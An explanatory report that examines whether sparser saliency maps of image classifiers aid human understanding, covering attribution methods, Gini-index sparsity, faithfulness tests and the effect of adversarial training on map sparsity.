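# Do sparser saliency maps help people understand image classifiers?

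## What a saliency map shows and what makes one sparse

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "gazelle" or "teapot". Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic units with weights tuned on many labelled pictures. The network computes a number for every possible label, called the class score, and returns the label with the highest score. Anyone with the network's file can inspect the arithmetic, but there is a great deal of it, and reading it does not explain why the network labelled a particular photograph "gazelle".

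A saliency map partially explains a classifier's output for one picture and one label. It scores each pixel, or each small region, by its importance to the classifier's score for that label. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap, with high scores shown as bright areas. A saliency map is also called an attribution map or a sensitivity map. Many of these maps show scattered bright specks, loosely concentrated around the object. Researchers have worked hard to make them sparser, so that a few pixels hold most of the total score, because they expect people to find sparse maps easier to use.

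### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest method is the vanilla gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is more complicated, but close to any one picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that sum are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The method takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour picture, keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network (backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from output to input).

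A pixel can contribute a lot to the output and still have a gradient of zero, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block in these networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the vanilla gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ is the only thing that raised the output.

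Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$, for pictures typically a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real picture and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the picture and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

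*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, the specks. The method makes many copies of the picture, adds a little random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, judged by eye, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. The averaging can be applied to any gradient method, including Integrated Gradients.

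Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), produces sparse maps by construction. It changes the backward pass to discard negative signals at each ReLU. A pixel stays visible only if a path of positive influence connects it to the output, so the map contains many more zeros than the plain gradient, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

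*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser kind of map. A convolutional network passes the picture through layers, each of which outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM usually works at the last such layer. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages that gradient over the grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values. The grid is small, so stretching it to the size of the picture gives soft blobs instead of specks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual argument for Grad-CAM, which is that this layer has less resolution than the pixels but carries more information about the class.

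Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the class score, but it passes back the score itself. At each layer, a fixed rule divides a unit's share among the units that feed it, roughly according to how much each contributed, and the pixels' shares form the map. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function but differ internally.

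LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches, hides random selections of them, and records the class score each time. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the score from which patches were visible, and a patch's weight in that model is its importance. The user commonly chooses how many patches to display, so the map's sparsity is partly a setting.

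### Why gradient maps look noisy

In this literature, "noise" can mean marks on pixels that the model did not rely on, or marks that change erratically between nearly identical pictures. The two often occur together, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Smilkov and colleagues have good evidence for the second explanation. They changed a correctly classified picture in small steps towards a copy that no human could tell from the original. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated by amounts that were large even compared with the largest derivative in the whole picture. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope can jump wherever two pieces meet. On this account, the specks depend on the picture's exact pixel values, and averaging the derivatives over nearby pictures removes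 them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) supports part of this account with theorems showing that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and averaging over perturbed inputs damps it.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) instead propose that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If part of the background produces a positive value at a ReLU, that value passes through, and the gradient there is not zero during the backward pass. Repeated multiplication through the layers can then inflate an initially small value. Their method, Rectified Gradient, blocks the backward signal at units whose importance falls below a threshold.

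To show that maps can mark useless pixels, they replaced the top left corner of every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the label, and accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps still marked it. In a second experiment, on 100 pictures, they switched off parts of the network's intermediate layers. Switching off the parts that corresponded to the object lowered the score for the correct class much more than switching off those for the background, even though object and background features seemed to pass through the layers about equally often. They judged that frequency by eye and left the counting to future work.

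The patch experiment is clever, but it doesn't settle whether the marks in the corner are noise in the first sense. A patch with no information about the label can still affect the network. Convolutional filters run over the whole picture, so changing the random pixels in the corner may slightly shift the class score. If so, the marks correctly record a sensitivity that is useless for classification. Kim and colleagues make a related point, that the result does not mean all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

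Smilkov and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that the specks accurately show what affects the network's output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that were identical except for how sharp the bend in the ReLU was. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of a subset of ImageNet, with ten random starts each, the gradient maps had more fine detail the closer the unit came to an ordinary ReLU. All the maps were made the same way, so at least some of this detail must come from the network. They take this as a sign that ReLU networks really do depend on very fine detail in the picture.

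These accounts are compatible, and each probably explains some of the specks. Saturation, by contrast, mostly explains missing marks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether the noise reflects what the model has learned or the limits of the method. Removing specks to get a cleaner map may therefore remove an artefact or accurate but unhelpful information about the network, and the map can look equally tidy in both cases.

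### Measuring sparsity with the Gini index

The measure that several of these studies use is the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have, and only the Gini index had all six. Applied to a map, it treats the pixels as people and their scores as wealth. Take the absolute values of the $N$ scores, sort them from smallest to largest as $c_{(1)} \le c_{(2)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, and write $\|c\|_1$ for their sum. Then

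$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

If all scores are equal, $G$ is 0. If only one pixel has a nonzero score, $G$ is $1 - 1/N$, which is nearly 1 for a real picture.

In an example invented for this report, an object fills 20 cells of a 100-cell grid, and the map marks each of those cells 1 and the rest 0. After sorting, the marked cells occupy the last 20 places, where the bracketed weights run from 0.195 down to 0.005 and add up to 2. Each marked cell holds one twentieth of the map's total, so the sum in the formula is 2/20 = 0.1, and $G = 1 - 0.2 = 0.80$.

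Now put a grey haze over the background, with all 80 background cells at 0.5. The total rises to 60. The background cells have weights that add up to 48 and contribute 24 at half strength; the object cells contribute 2 as before. The sum is 26/60, and $G$ falls to 0.13. Finally, drop the haze and mark only half of the object, 10 cells. The same arithmetic gives 0.90. (For any map with $m$ equal marks and zeros elsewhere the formula shrinks to $1 - m/N$.)

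| Map on the 100-cell grid | Gini index | Maximum divided by mean, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object at 1, background at 0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Whole object at 1, background at 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 |
| Half the object at 1, everything else at 0 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 scattered background cells at 1, everything else at 0 | 0.80 | 5 |

The right-hand column uses another measure, from Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then divide the maximum by the mean. Rescaling removes an even haze, so the first two maps get the same value, although their Gini indices are very far apart. Whether one method gives "sparser" maps than another therefore depends on the measure and on how the scores were processed beforehand.

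Some of the processing before a map is displayed has little to do with the classifier. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and that the displayed map can be almost entirely black unless these values are capped (they use the 99th percentile). The cap makes the map legible and lowers the Gini index of what the viewer sees. Some methods multiply the map by the picture as a last step, which prevents pixels with the value 0 from ever being highlighted. If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) found this bias in Rectified Gradient and proposed leaving the multiplication out.

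Blank areas of an image also raise the index, because they add zeros to the map. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed that pictures of handwritten digits, which are mostly black, can give high values even with an ordinary network, so they report the change in the index between models.

### What a sparse map need not be

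The formula first sorts the scores, which discards their positions, so rearranging the cells doesn't change the resulting value. In the last row of the table, twenty specks scattered over the background get 0.80, the same value as the compact patch that covers the object.

A sparse map is not necessarily compact, with its marks close together, or smooth, with similar scores at neighbouring pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues call a map simpler when it is smoother. They measure smoothness by how much fine spatial detail the map contains, which, unlike sparsity, depends on how the scores are arranged. Other researchers call a map simple when it is sparse. A Grad-CAM blob can be very smooth without being sparse, because it can cover half the picture. A sparse map can also be noisy in two senses. Its few marks may sit on pixels the model never relied on, and they may jump when the picture changes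 imperceptibly.

Most importantly, a sparse map need not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what the model used. Suppose the classifier in the 100-cell example used all 20 object cells equally. The map of half the object then omits half of the cells the classifier used, and that omission is why it has the highest Gini index in the table. A common test of faithfulness deletes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class score or the accuracy falls. Gomez and colleagues point out that the test they examined uses only the ranking of the pixels. They stretched one map's scores to different degrees, which changed how focused it looked but not its test results. The clean and hazy maps of the object would likewise do equally well, since both rank the same 20 cells first.

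Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person would have marked. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness because a map that neatly covers the object looks right. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues also marks the leaf underneath. Someone asked to outline the butterfly would leave the leaf out, but the classifier may use the leaf as context, in which case the map that includes it is less plausible but more faithful. Stability is how little a map changes when the input or the model's output changes only a little. The fluctuating derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues measured are an example of instability.

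Published definitions often blur these distinctions. Chalasani and colleagues call a map sparse when irrelevant or weakly relevant features get negligible scores. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as concentration on a small set of relevant features. Both papers measure sparsity with the Gini index, which doesn't take relevance into account, though Suwal and colleagues also test faithfulness separately. A sparse map is also different from a sparse network, in which many of the connection weights are zero.

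### What "easier to use" can mean

Chalasani and colleagues call sparse explanations human-friendly, and Suwal and colleagues call sparse maps more comprehensible. Gomez and colleagues are more guarded: one could argue, they write, that a narrow focus makes a map easier to understand, but this remains to be tested on people. A test needs something to measure, and studies have chosen quite different things:

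- Higher ratings. People look at maps and say which they prefer, or how clear, helpful or trustworthy they find them.
- Quicker reading. People take less time over a map, or report less effort.
- Correct reading of the map. People can say which regions it marks, or notice that it marks something it should not.
- Correct prediction of the model. People see a picture and its map and say what the classifier will answer. This is output prediction, also known as forward simulation, and the person has to match the classifier even where the classifier is wrong.
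- Better decisions. People do some task of their own with the map's help, such as labelling pictures correctly, catching the classifier's mistakes or choosing between two classifiers. *Grad-CAM* reports a study of the last sort, in which untrained users managed to tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

A sparser map could easily do well on the first two and badly on the others. The half-object map from the grid is tidy and quick to read, but it would mislead a viewer about how much of the object the classifier needs.

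## Why sparser maps are expected to help, and the objections

Papers on sparser maps usually give the benefit to people a sentence or two and then move on to the method. Nobody in this literature seems to have written the reasoning out in full, but it needs something like these four premises:

1. Marks on pixels that had nothing to do with the output cost the viewer effort.
2. The marks that a sparser map leaves out are marks of that kind.
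3. A viewer who spends less effort on a map ends up understanding the classifier better.
4. Viewers take the remaining marks at face value. They assume that the classifier used the marked regions and did not use the blank ones.

If all four premises hold, sparser maps help people understand classifiers. The face-value premise is easy to overlook, but without it, a map could be accurate and quick to read and still might not change what the viewer believes. Taking the map at face value also makes it more important that only useless marks are left out, because someone who reads blank regions as "not used" will be misled if the map omits real evidence.

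### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

Chalasani and colleagues motivate sparsity with a loan decision. They say customers, data scientists and regulators all want a simple reason for the decision, and sparse scores make it possible to list only the features that contributed a lot. Their only source for calling this human-friendly is Molnar (2019), whose book on interpretable machine learning has a chapter called *Human-friendly Explanations*. Molnar advises giving one to three reasons, even when there were more causes. He bases this advice on Miller's large survey of research on how people explain things. His example is television news, where a commentator blames a lost match only on a weak defence.

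Some human evidence therefore supports the claim indirectly, but it concerns the number of reasons in an explanation, not the number of pixels in a map. A thousand bright pixels on a dog's head amount to one reason (the head), whereas forty bright pixels divided among an ear, the collar, the grass and the sky amount to four. A high Gini index doesn't bring the number of marks close to three either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and a map of it with equally bright marked pixels and an index of 0.90 still marks about 100 of them. Molnar's advice suits maps made of patches better, and he praises LIME for following it.

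Molnar tells readers to ignore the advice when they are debugging a model or when the law requires them to specify every influencing feature, because they then need a complete account of the causes. These exceptions plausibly cover two of the three groups in the loan example, the data scientists and the regulators.

*Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) also cites Miller, for the view that explanations must be selective because people often can't understand a full explanation of a complex model. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis* (2019) calls sparse explanations a "much-touted benefit" of older models such as decision trees, and contrasts them with the dense scores that most saliency methods produce. But a decision tree's explanation is a short list of conditions, which is again rather different from a heatmap.

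Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue instead, in *GANMEX*, that sparser contrastive maps are more likely to be correct. A contrastive map is meant to show why a classifier chose one label over another, such as "apple" over "orange", so they reason that it should mark only what distinguishes the two classes. They support the claim with this reasoning and a set of computed measures, and don't address whether sparser maps help viewers. To make the maps, they replace the black baseline picture of Integrated Gradients with a realistic picture of the other class that resembles the original as closely as possible. A generative adversarial network (a network trained to produce convincing pictures) supplies this picture.

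The argument from contrastive questions is better than the appeal to human-friendliness, as far as it goes. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) use the same idea in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, where asking "why this output instead of that one?" reduces the features to those that play a main part in the contrast. In Molnar's medical example, a complete answer to why a drug failed for a patient might mention ten years of illness, eleven over-expressed genes and a fast metabolism, whereas a comparison with a patient who responded might leave only one combination of genes. The shorter answer is complete for the narrower question, but trimming the answer to the original question would make it incomplete, even if the Gini index rose by the same amount.

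Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) make the most explicit claim about viewers in *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of explanation methods for object detectors (networks that locate and label the objects in a picture). They list sparsity under "cognitive relief", meaning a lighter mental burden and less uncertainty for the user. They say a highly focused map is clearer and easier to understand, and can significantly influence how well users understand the model and how much they trust it. They measure sparsity as the maximum score divided by the mean, which does not depend on where the marks lie, so by this standard scattered specks provide as much relief as a compact patch.

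Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad cite one work for all this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. That study has human data, but of another kind. For classifiers, Liu and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they named the object in a picture or explained its label. For detectors, they recorded eye movements as people searched street scenes for vehicles. They then tuned their maps to better match where people had looked. This made the maps for image classifiers more plausible but less faithful, which gives little reason to expect that a map that suits human viewers will inform them better.

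*Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on pruning (removing connections from) networks used in vehicles, gives the simplest version of the claim, stating without a citation that higher sparsity leads to "more comprehensible and human-friendly explanations". Earlier, the paper lists not needing human validation as an advantage of quantitative measures. The Gini index can measure how concentrated a map is without human validation, but no formula applied to the map alone can establish whether people find it comprehensible.

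*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) is one exception to this pattern. In its study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated maps for sufficiency and trust, but such ratings don't directly test understanding.

### Effort and understanding

The most plausible of the premises is that useless marks take effort to read. Someone looking at specks all over a photograph has to decide which of them matter. The effort probably depends on how the marks are arranged as well as how many there are. A method could thin a solid blob into scattered dots, which would raise the sparsity index but make the map slower to read. The format matters too. When a loan decision is explained as a list, every extra feature is another line to read, whereas a viewer takes in much of a picture at a glance. Researchers can measure the extra effort through response times, which some experiments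 have recorded.

The step from less effort to better understanding is less certain, because removing material reduces effort whether or not the material was useful. Molnar observes that the fidelity of an explanation matters less to people than its selectivity, its contrast and its social side. If he is right, viewers may be as content with a sparse map that misleads them as with an accurate one, and their comfort and speed will not show which kind they have.

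Some of the effort of reading a messy map may even be useful. A viewer puzzling over one may go back to the photograph, notice a mark on the background and wonder whether the classifier relies on that part of the image. This is speculation, but the premise rules it out without evidence.

### What the missing marks were

"Irrelevant" can mean irrelevant to the true label or irrelevant to the classifier's output, and arguments for sparsity tend to mix the two meanings. Chalasani and colleagues write that irrelevant or weakly relevant features often end up with significant contributions because of artefacts in the training data or process. But if a feature contributes significantly to the output, a faithful map should mark it, even if the feature has little or nothing to do with the label. That mark may be the most useful one on the map, because it exposes a flaw in the classifier.

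Their own remedy, adversarial training, avoids this difficulty. It trains the network on pictures altered to mislead it, which is meant to make the network rely less on weak features. The sparser map therefore describes a different network. The difficulty remains for methods that make the map sparser without changing the network.

Some classifiers may also use evidence spread thinly over the whole picture, such as the texture of grass or fur. Suppose a classifier on the 100-cell grid uses 60 cells equally, each adding 1 to a class score of 60. A faithful map marks all 60 and has a Gini index of 0.40. Trimming the map to 10 cells raises the index to 0.90, but those cells account for only a sixth of the score. A viewer who takes the trimmed map at face value will expect the score to collapse if someone covers those 10 cells and to stay the same if someone covers the other 90. Covering the 10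 cells actually lowers the score only to 50, while covering the other 90 lowers it to 10.

The choice of which 10 cells to keep is arbitrary, because all 60 are equally important. One could draw six such maps that share no cells, each with an index of 0.90, and each would appear to show which part of the image the classifier used. Molnar describes the same problem with verbal explanations. When different features can support a good prediction, more than one selective explanation of that prediction is possible.

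Evidence in the background of an image raises a similar problem. In their review, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad also describe a detector that may recognise a frisbee largely by the dog that often appears beside one in the training pictures. A sparse map that marked only the frisbee would hide any reliance on the dog.

Shih and colleagues give two real cases in which sparsity does not indicate correctness. In one, the map should explain why the classifier did not call a handwritten 0 a 6. Turning the 0 into a 6 would require erasing the stroke at the top right and adding a stroke to close the lower loop. The pixels where the missing stroke would go are black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can never mark them, even though the absence of that stroke is half of the answer. Shih and colleagues suspected that maps with a black baseline were sparse partly because they hid key features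 in this way. Across the handwritten digits, the black baseline gave a Gini index of 0.91 and their own baseline gave 0.92, so the index hardly separates a method that hides these features from one designed to avoid hiding them.

Their other case is a classifier that distinguishes apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so a correct map should show that colour matters, and colour covers the whole fruit. Maps made with black, white or blurred baselines often marked only the edges, which falsely suggested that the classifier relied on shape. Maps from their own method covered the whole fruit. An outline has fewer pixels than the area inside it, so the misleading map was probably the sparser one.

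None of this shows that sparser maps generally omit real evidence. Suwal and colleagues found that moderately pruning a network raised both the sparsity and the measured faithfulness of its maps. Whether the missing marks were irrelevant has to be tested separately for each method and network, because a Gini index measures only sparsity.

### The objections of Yang, Folke and Shafto

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) complain that researchers who consider interpretability at all often treat it as a synonym for sparsity. Yang and colleagues raise three objections.

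Sparsity takes many forms, and its effect may depend on the user's expertise, how the explanation is presented and the task. Yang and colleagues mention experiments on particular forms of sparsity, but think there are too many combinations to test exhaustively. Results for lists of loan criteria may therefore not apply to heatmaps, and results for novices may not apply to engineers. The right number of marks may also depend on the user's question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is still no consensus on what saliency maps are for. They distinguish questions that a single heatmap tends to blur together, such as "Why Husky?", "Why Dog?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". If a viewer has a narrow question and the map answers a broader one, removing marks will not fix the mismatch.

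They also argue that sparsity often reduces expressivity, the range of things an explanation can convey. Suppose one classifier recognises ducks by the beak alone and another by the beak and, a little less, the water behind it. A map with room for only one region marks the beak in both cases. Both maps are correct, but the viewer cannot tell which classifier will fail on a duck standing on grass. The objection therefore applies even when the map marks the most important evidence. Yang and colleagues support the trade-off by citing a position paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, so here too the critics offer an argument and no measurement.

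The objection they call most important is that a focus on sparsity ignores the viewer's own inferences. The important outcome is what a person concludes about the classifier after seeing the map, and that depends partly on the person's expectations. In their theory, viewers compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify a label. If that is right, the face-value premise is false as stated. The same few marks on a snout could persuade one viewer that the classifier said "dog" but fail to persuade another who would have marked the ears. Molnar's chapter also warns that people tend to devalue or ignore explanations that conflict with their beliefs. An accurate sparse map of a classifier that relies on something strange could therefore fail to convince anyone.

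This last objection is more serious than the other two. If viewers interpret maps through their own expectations, then no property of the map alone, including the Gini index, can measure how well people will understand it. Researchers could address the other two objections by running more studies across users and tasks, and by using a less drastic cut-off to limit the loss of expressivity.

### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

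The best reply is to make the weaker claim that if two maps are equally faithful, the sparser one is preferable. Yang and colleagues nearly accept this. They agree that sparse explanations are "typically preferable" to more complex ones, and object only to considering sparsity alone.

Put this way, the case holds up against most of the objections. It doesn't depend on sparsity being the same as interpretability. The expressivity objection is much weaker, because a map that left out important evidence would not normally count as equally faithful. And because the preference for sparser maps is only a default, people can set it aside for a specific reason, as when an engineer wants to see every weak influence on the output.

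The reply is reasonable, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the published claims. It doesn't justify accepting a less faithful map because it is cleaner, or show that a higher Gini index means people understand more. It is also hard to apply when the sparser map comes from a retrained or pruned network, because the two maps then explain different classifiers, and choosing between them partly means choosing between the networks.

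It is also difficult to tell whether two maps are equally faithful. They can tie on a deletion test that uses only the ranking of the pixels, even if one of them makes a faint background influence almost invisible. Even when two maps are equally faithful, the claim that people do better with the sparser one is empirical, and Yang and colleagues cite nothing to support their concession.

### What would count for or against each premise

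Testing whether useless marks take effort to read requires marks that are certainly useless. One way to get them is to use a classifier that never receives the outer border of the picture and add marks to that border on some of the maps. If people take longer over those maps or report more effort, that supports the premise. If their times stay the same, or change only when the added marks are scattered, the amount of marking matters less than the argument assumes.

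An experimenter can test whether the missing marks were irrelevant to the classifier without human participants, by altering all the pixels whose marks have disappeared and checking whether the class score changes. The pixels have to be altered together because, in the 60-cell example, each omitted cell contributes only a sixtieth of the score, but the fifty omitted cells together contribute five sixths. A score that barely changes supports the premise that the missing marks were irrelevant, and a large drop counts against it. Since altered pictures can look unlike anything in the network's training data, it would be wise to repeat the test with several ways of filling the gaps.

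To test whether easier maps improve understanding, a study must measure both effort and understanding in the same people, using equally faithful maps of the same network. More accurate predictions of the classifier's output with the maps people read faster, including on pictures the classifier gets wrong, would support the link. Faster or more confident answers that are no more accurate would undermine it. Ratings or response times alone are not enough to distinguish these outcomes.

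The premise that viewers take a map's marks at face value is best tested on pictures where the classifier relied on something viewers would not have marked, such as the dog beside the frisbee. If viewers shown an accurate map of such a picture correctly predict what the classifier will do when the dog is removed, they are taking the marks at face value. The premise fails if they still predict as though the classifier relied on the frisbee, or if viewers with different expectations draw different conclusions from the same map.

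## How maps are made sparser and what that does to their accuracy

The quickest way to make a map sparser is to delete the low scores from an existing map, but this can remove real evidence. Researchers can also train the classifier to have sparse gradients, or prune it, and then compute an ordinary map of the changed network. This avoids the risk of deleting evidence from the map, but the map then explains a different classifier, often a less accurate one.

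### Deleting low scores from a finished map

One way to make a saliency map sparser is to rank its pixels by the size of their scores and set every score below a cut-off to zero. Sparsified SmoothGrad does this to the averaged map that SmoothGrad produces. MoreauGrad instead produces a sparse map directly, by solving an optimisation problem with a sparsity penalty.

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) show that deleting the low scores from one image's gradient map made the map sparser but less faithful. Its Gini index rose from 41.64% to 71.53%, while its relative fidelity fell from 100% to 17.16%.

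Their fidelity measure runs the usual deletion test and averages the fall in the class score over its steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, $f$ is the class score and $L$ is the number of steps. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve" and is high if the map ranked the influential pixels first. Gong and colleagues then divide a map's AOPC by that of the plain gradient map of the same network. The trimmed map therefore scored about a sixth as high as the untrimmed one. The plain gradient map gets 100% by definition, however accurately it reflects what the network used.

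Trimming lowers this score because it ties all the deleted pixels at zero. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and trimming keeps the remaining pixels in the same order, but once those are removed, the test removes the tied pixels in an arbitrary order. For example, suppose the map for the classifier that uses 60 cells of the 100-cell grid equally is trimmed to 10 cells, and the test removes one cell at a time. After 10 steps, the trimmed map has a relative fidelity of 100%. If the tied cells are then removed in random order, its relative fidelity falls to about 88% after 20 steps and 69% after 60.

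The losses were much smaller than in the example when measured over more pictures. In their supplement, Gong and colleagues report that trimming the gradient map reduced its fidelity by 2.75% after 20 steps, 18.93% after 50 and 36.16% after 100, as one would expect from ties. Sparse MoreauGrad's fidelity was between 11% and 46% lower than SmoothGrad's. Sparsified SmoothGrad lost about 25% after 20 steps but only 18% after 100, so ties can't fully explain its losses.

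These losses are evidence against the premise that the faint scores a sparser map leaves out are useless. If those scores were pure noise, ranking pixels by them would have worked no better than putting the pixels in an arbitrary order.

Guided Backpropagation makes the map sparser during the backward pass, but the map can be clean regardless of what the network has learned. Gong and colleagues cite a sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, were insensitive to the model or to the process that generated its data.

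### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect classifiers against pictures that someone has altered imperceptibly to fool them. Each training step first looks for the alteration $\delta$ that does the most damage, changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to reduce its error on the altered picture. The objective is

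$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network gets the label $y$ wrong. In practice the search for $\delta$ takes one or several small steps in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.

Chalasani and colleagues work out why this concentrates attributions in one-layer networks, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $g$ is a convex function that never decreases. The most damaging alteration shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ against its weight and the label, which turns the loss into

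$$g\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\right)$$

Every unit of weight now costs $\varepsilon$, whichever feature it belongs to. What the weight brings in return depends on how closely the feature follows the label. They measure this by the feature's strength, $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, after centring the feature between its averages for the two labels. Suppose a feature is independent of the others once the label is known, and its weight is not zero. The average change $\overline{\Delta}_i$ that one training step makes to the weight then satisfies

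$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\overline{\Delta}_i \;\le\; \overline{g'}\left(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\right)$$

where $\overline{g'}$, the average slope of $g$, is never negative. The left side is positive if the weight grows and negative if it shrinks towards zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 has a negative right side, so its weight tends to shrink. Ordinary training has $\varepsilon = 0$, and there the same bound lets the weight grow. Integrated Gradients gives a feature in such a network a score proportional to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, so the feature's mark on the map fades along with its weight.

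This describes the average effect of a single step, not where training ends up, and it doesn't cover deep networks. For those, Gong and colleagues offer an approximate argument. A small $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\delta^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. The worst choice moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which adds about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1$. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the vanilla gradient of the class probability, so the penalty applies to the saliency map itself. Such penalties, called L1 penalties, tend to push small values to zero and leave a few large ones. The error in the approximation grows with the square of $\varepsilon$.

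An alternative is L1 regularisation, which puts the same kind of penalty on the network's weights. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two, using convolutional networks for images and logistic regression, a one-layer model, for tables of data. The gains below are for Integrated Gradients, relative to ordinary training.

| Data | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 regularisation | Accuracy lost |
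|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On tabular data, adversarial training and pushing the weights towards zero increase sparsity by about the same amount, as one would expect where a small weight directly means a small score. On images, adversarial training increases sparsity roughly 4 to 15 times as much, so pushing the weights towards zero does little to make a deep network's maps sparse. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar results on the two data sets of small greyscale images.

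The gains on pictures are modest in absolute terms. If all marks on a map were equally bright, a gain of 0.081 on a CIFAR-10 picture would mean about 83 fewer marked pixels out of 1,024. That difference may be visible, but it is much smaller than the thirty-point jump in the single picture that Gong and colleagues trimmed.

Adversarial training can also make maps more stable. For one-layer networks, Chalasani and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on unstable attributions. They measure instability by applying Integrated Gradients to the loss, from a picture to its worst nearby copy.

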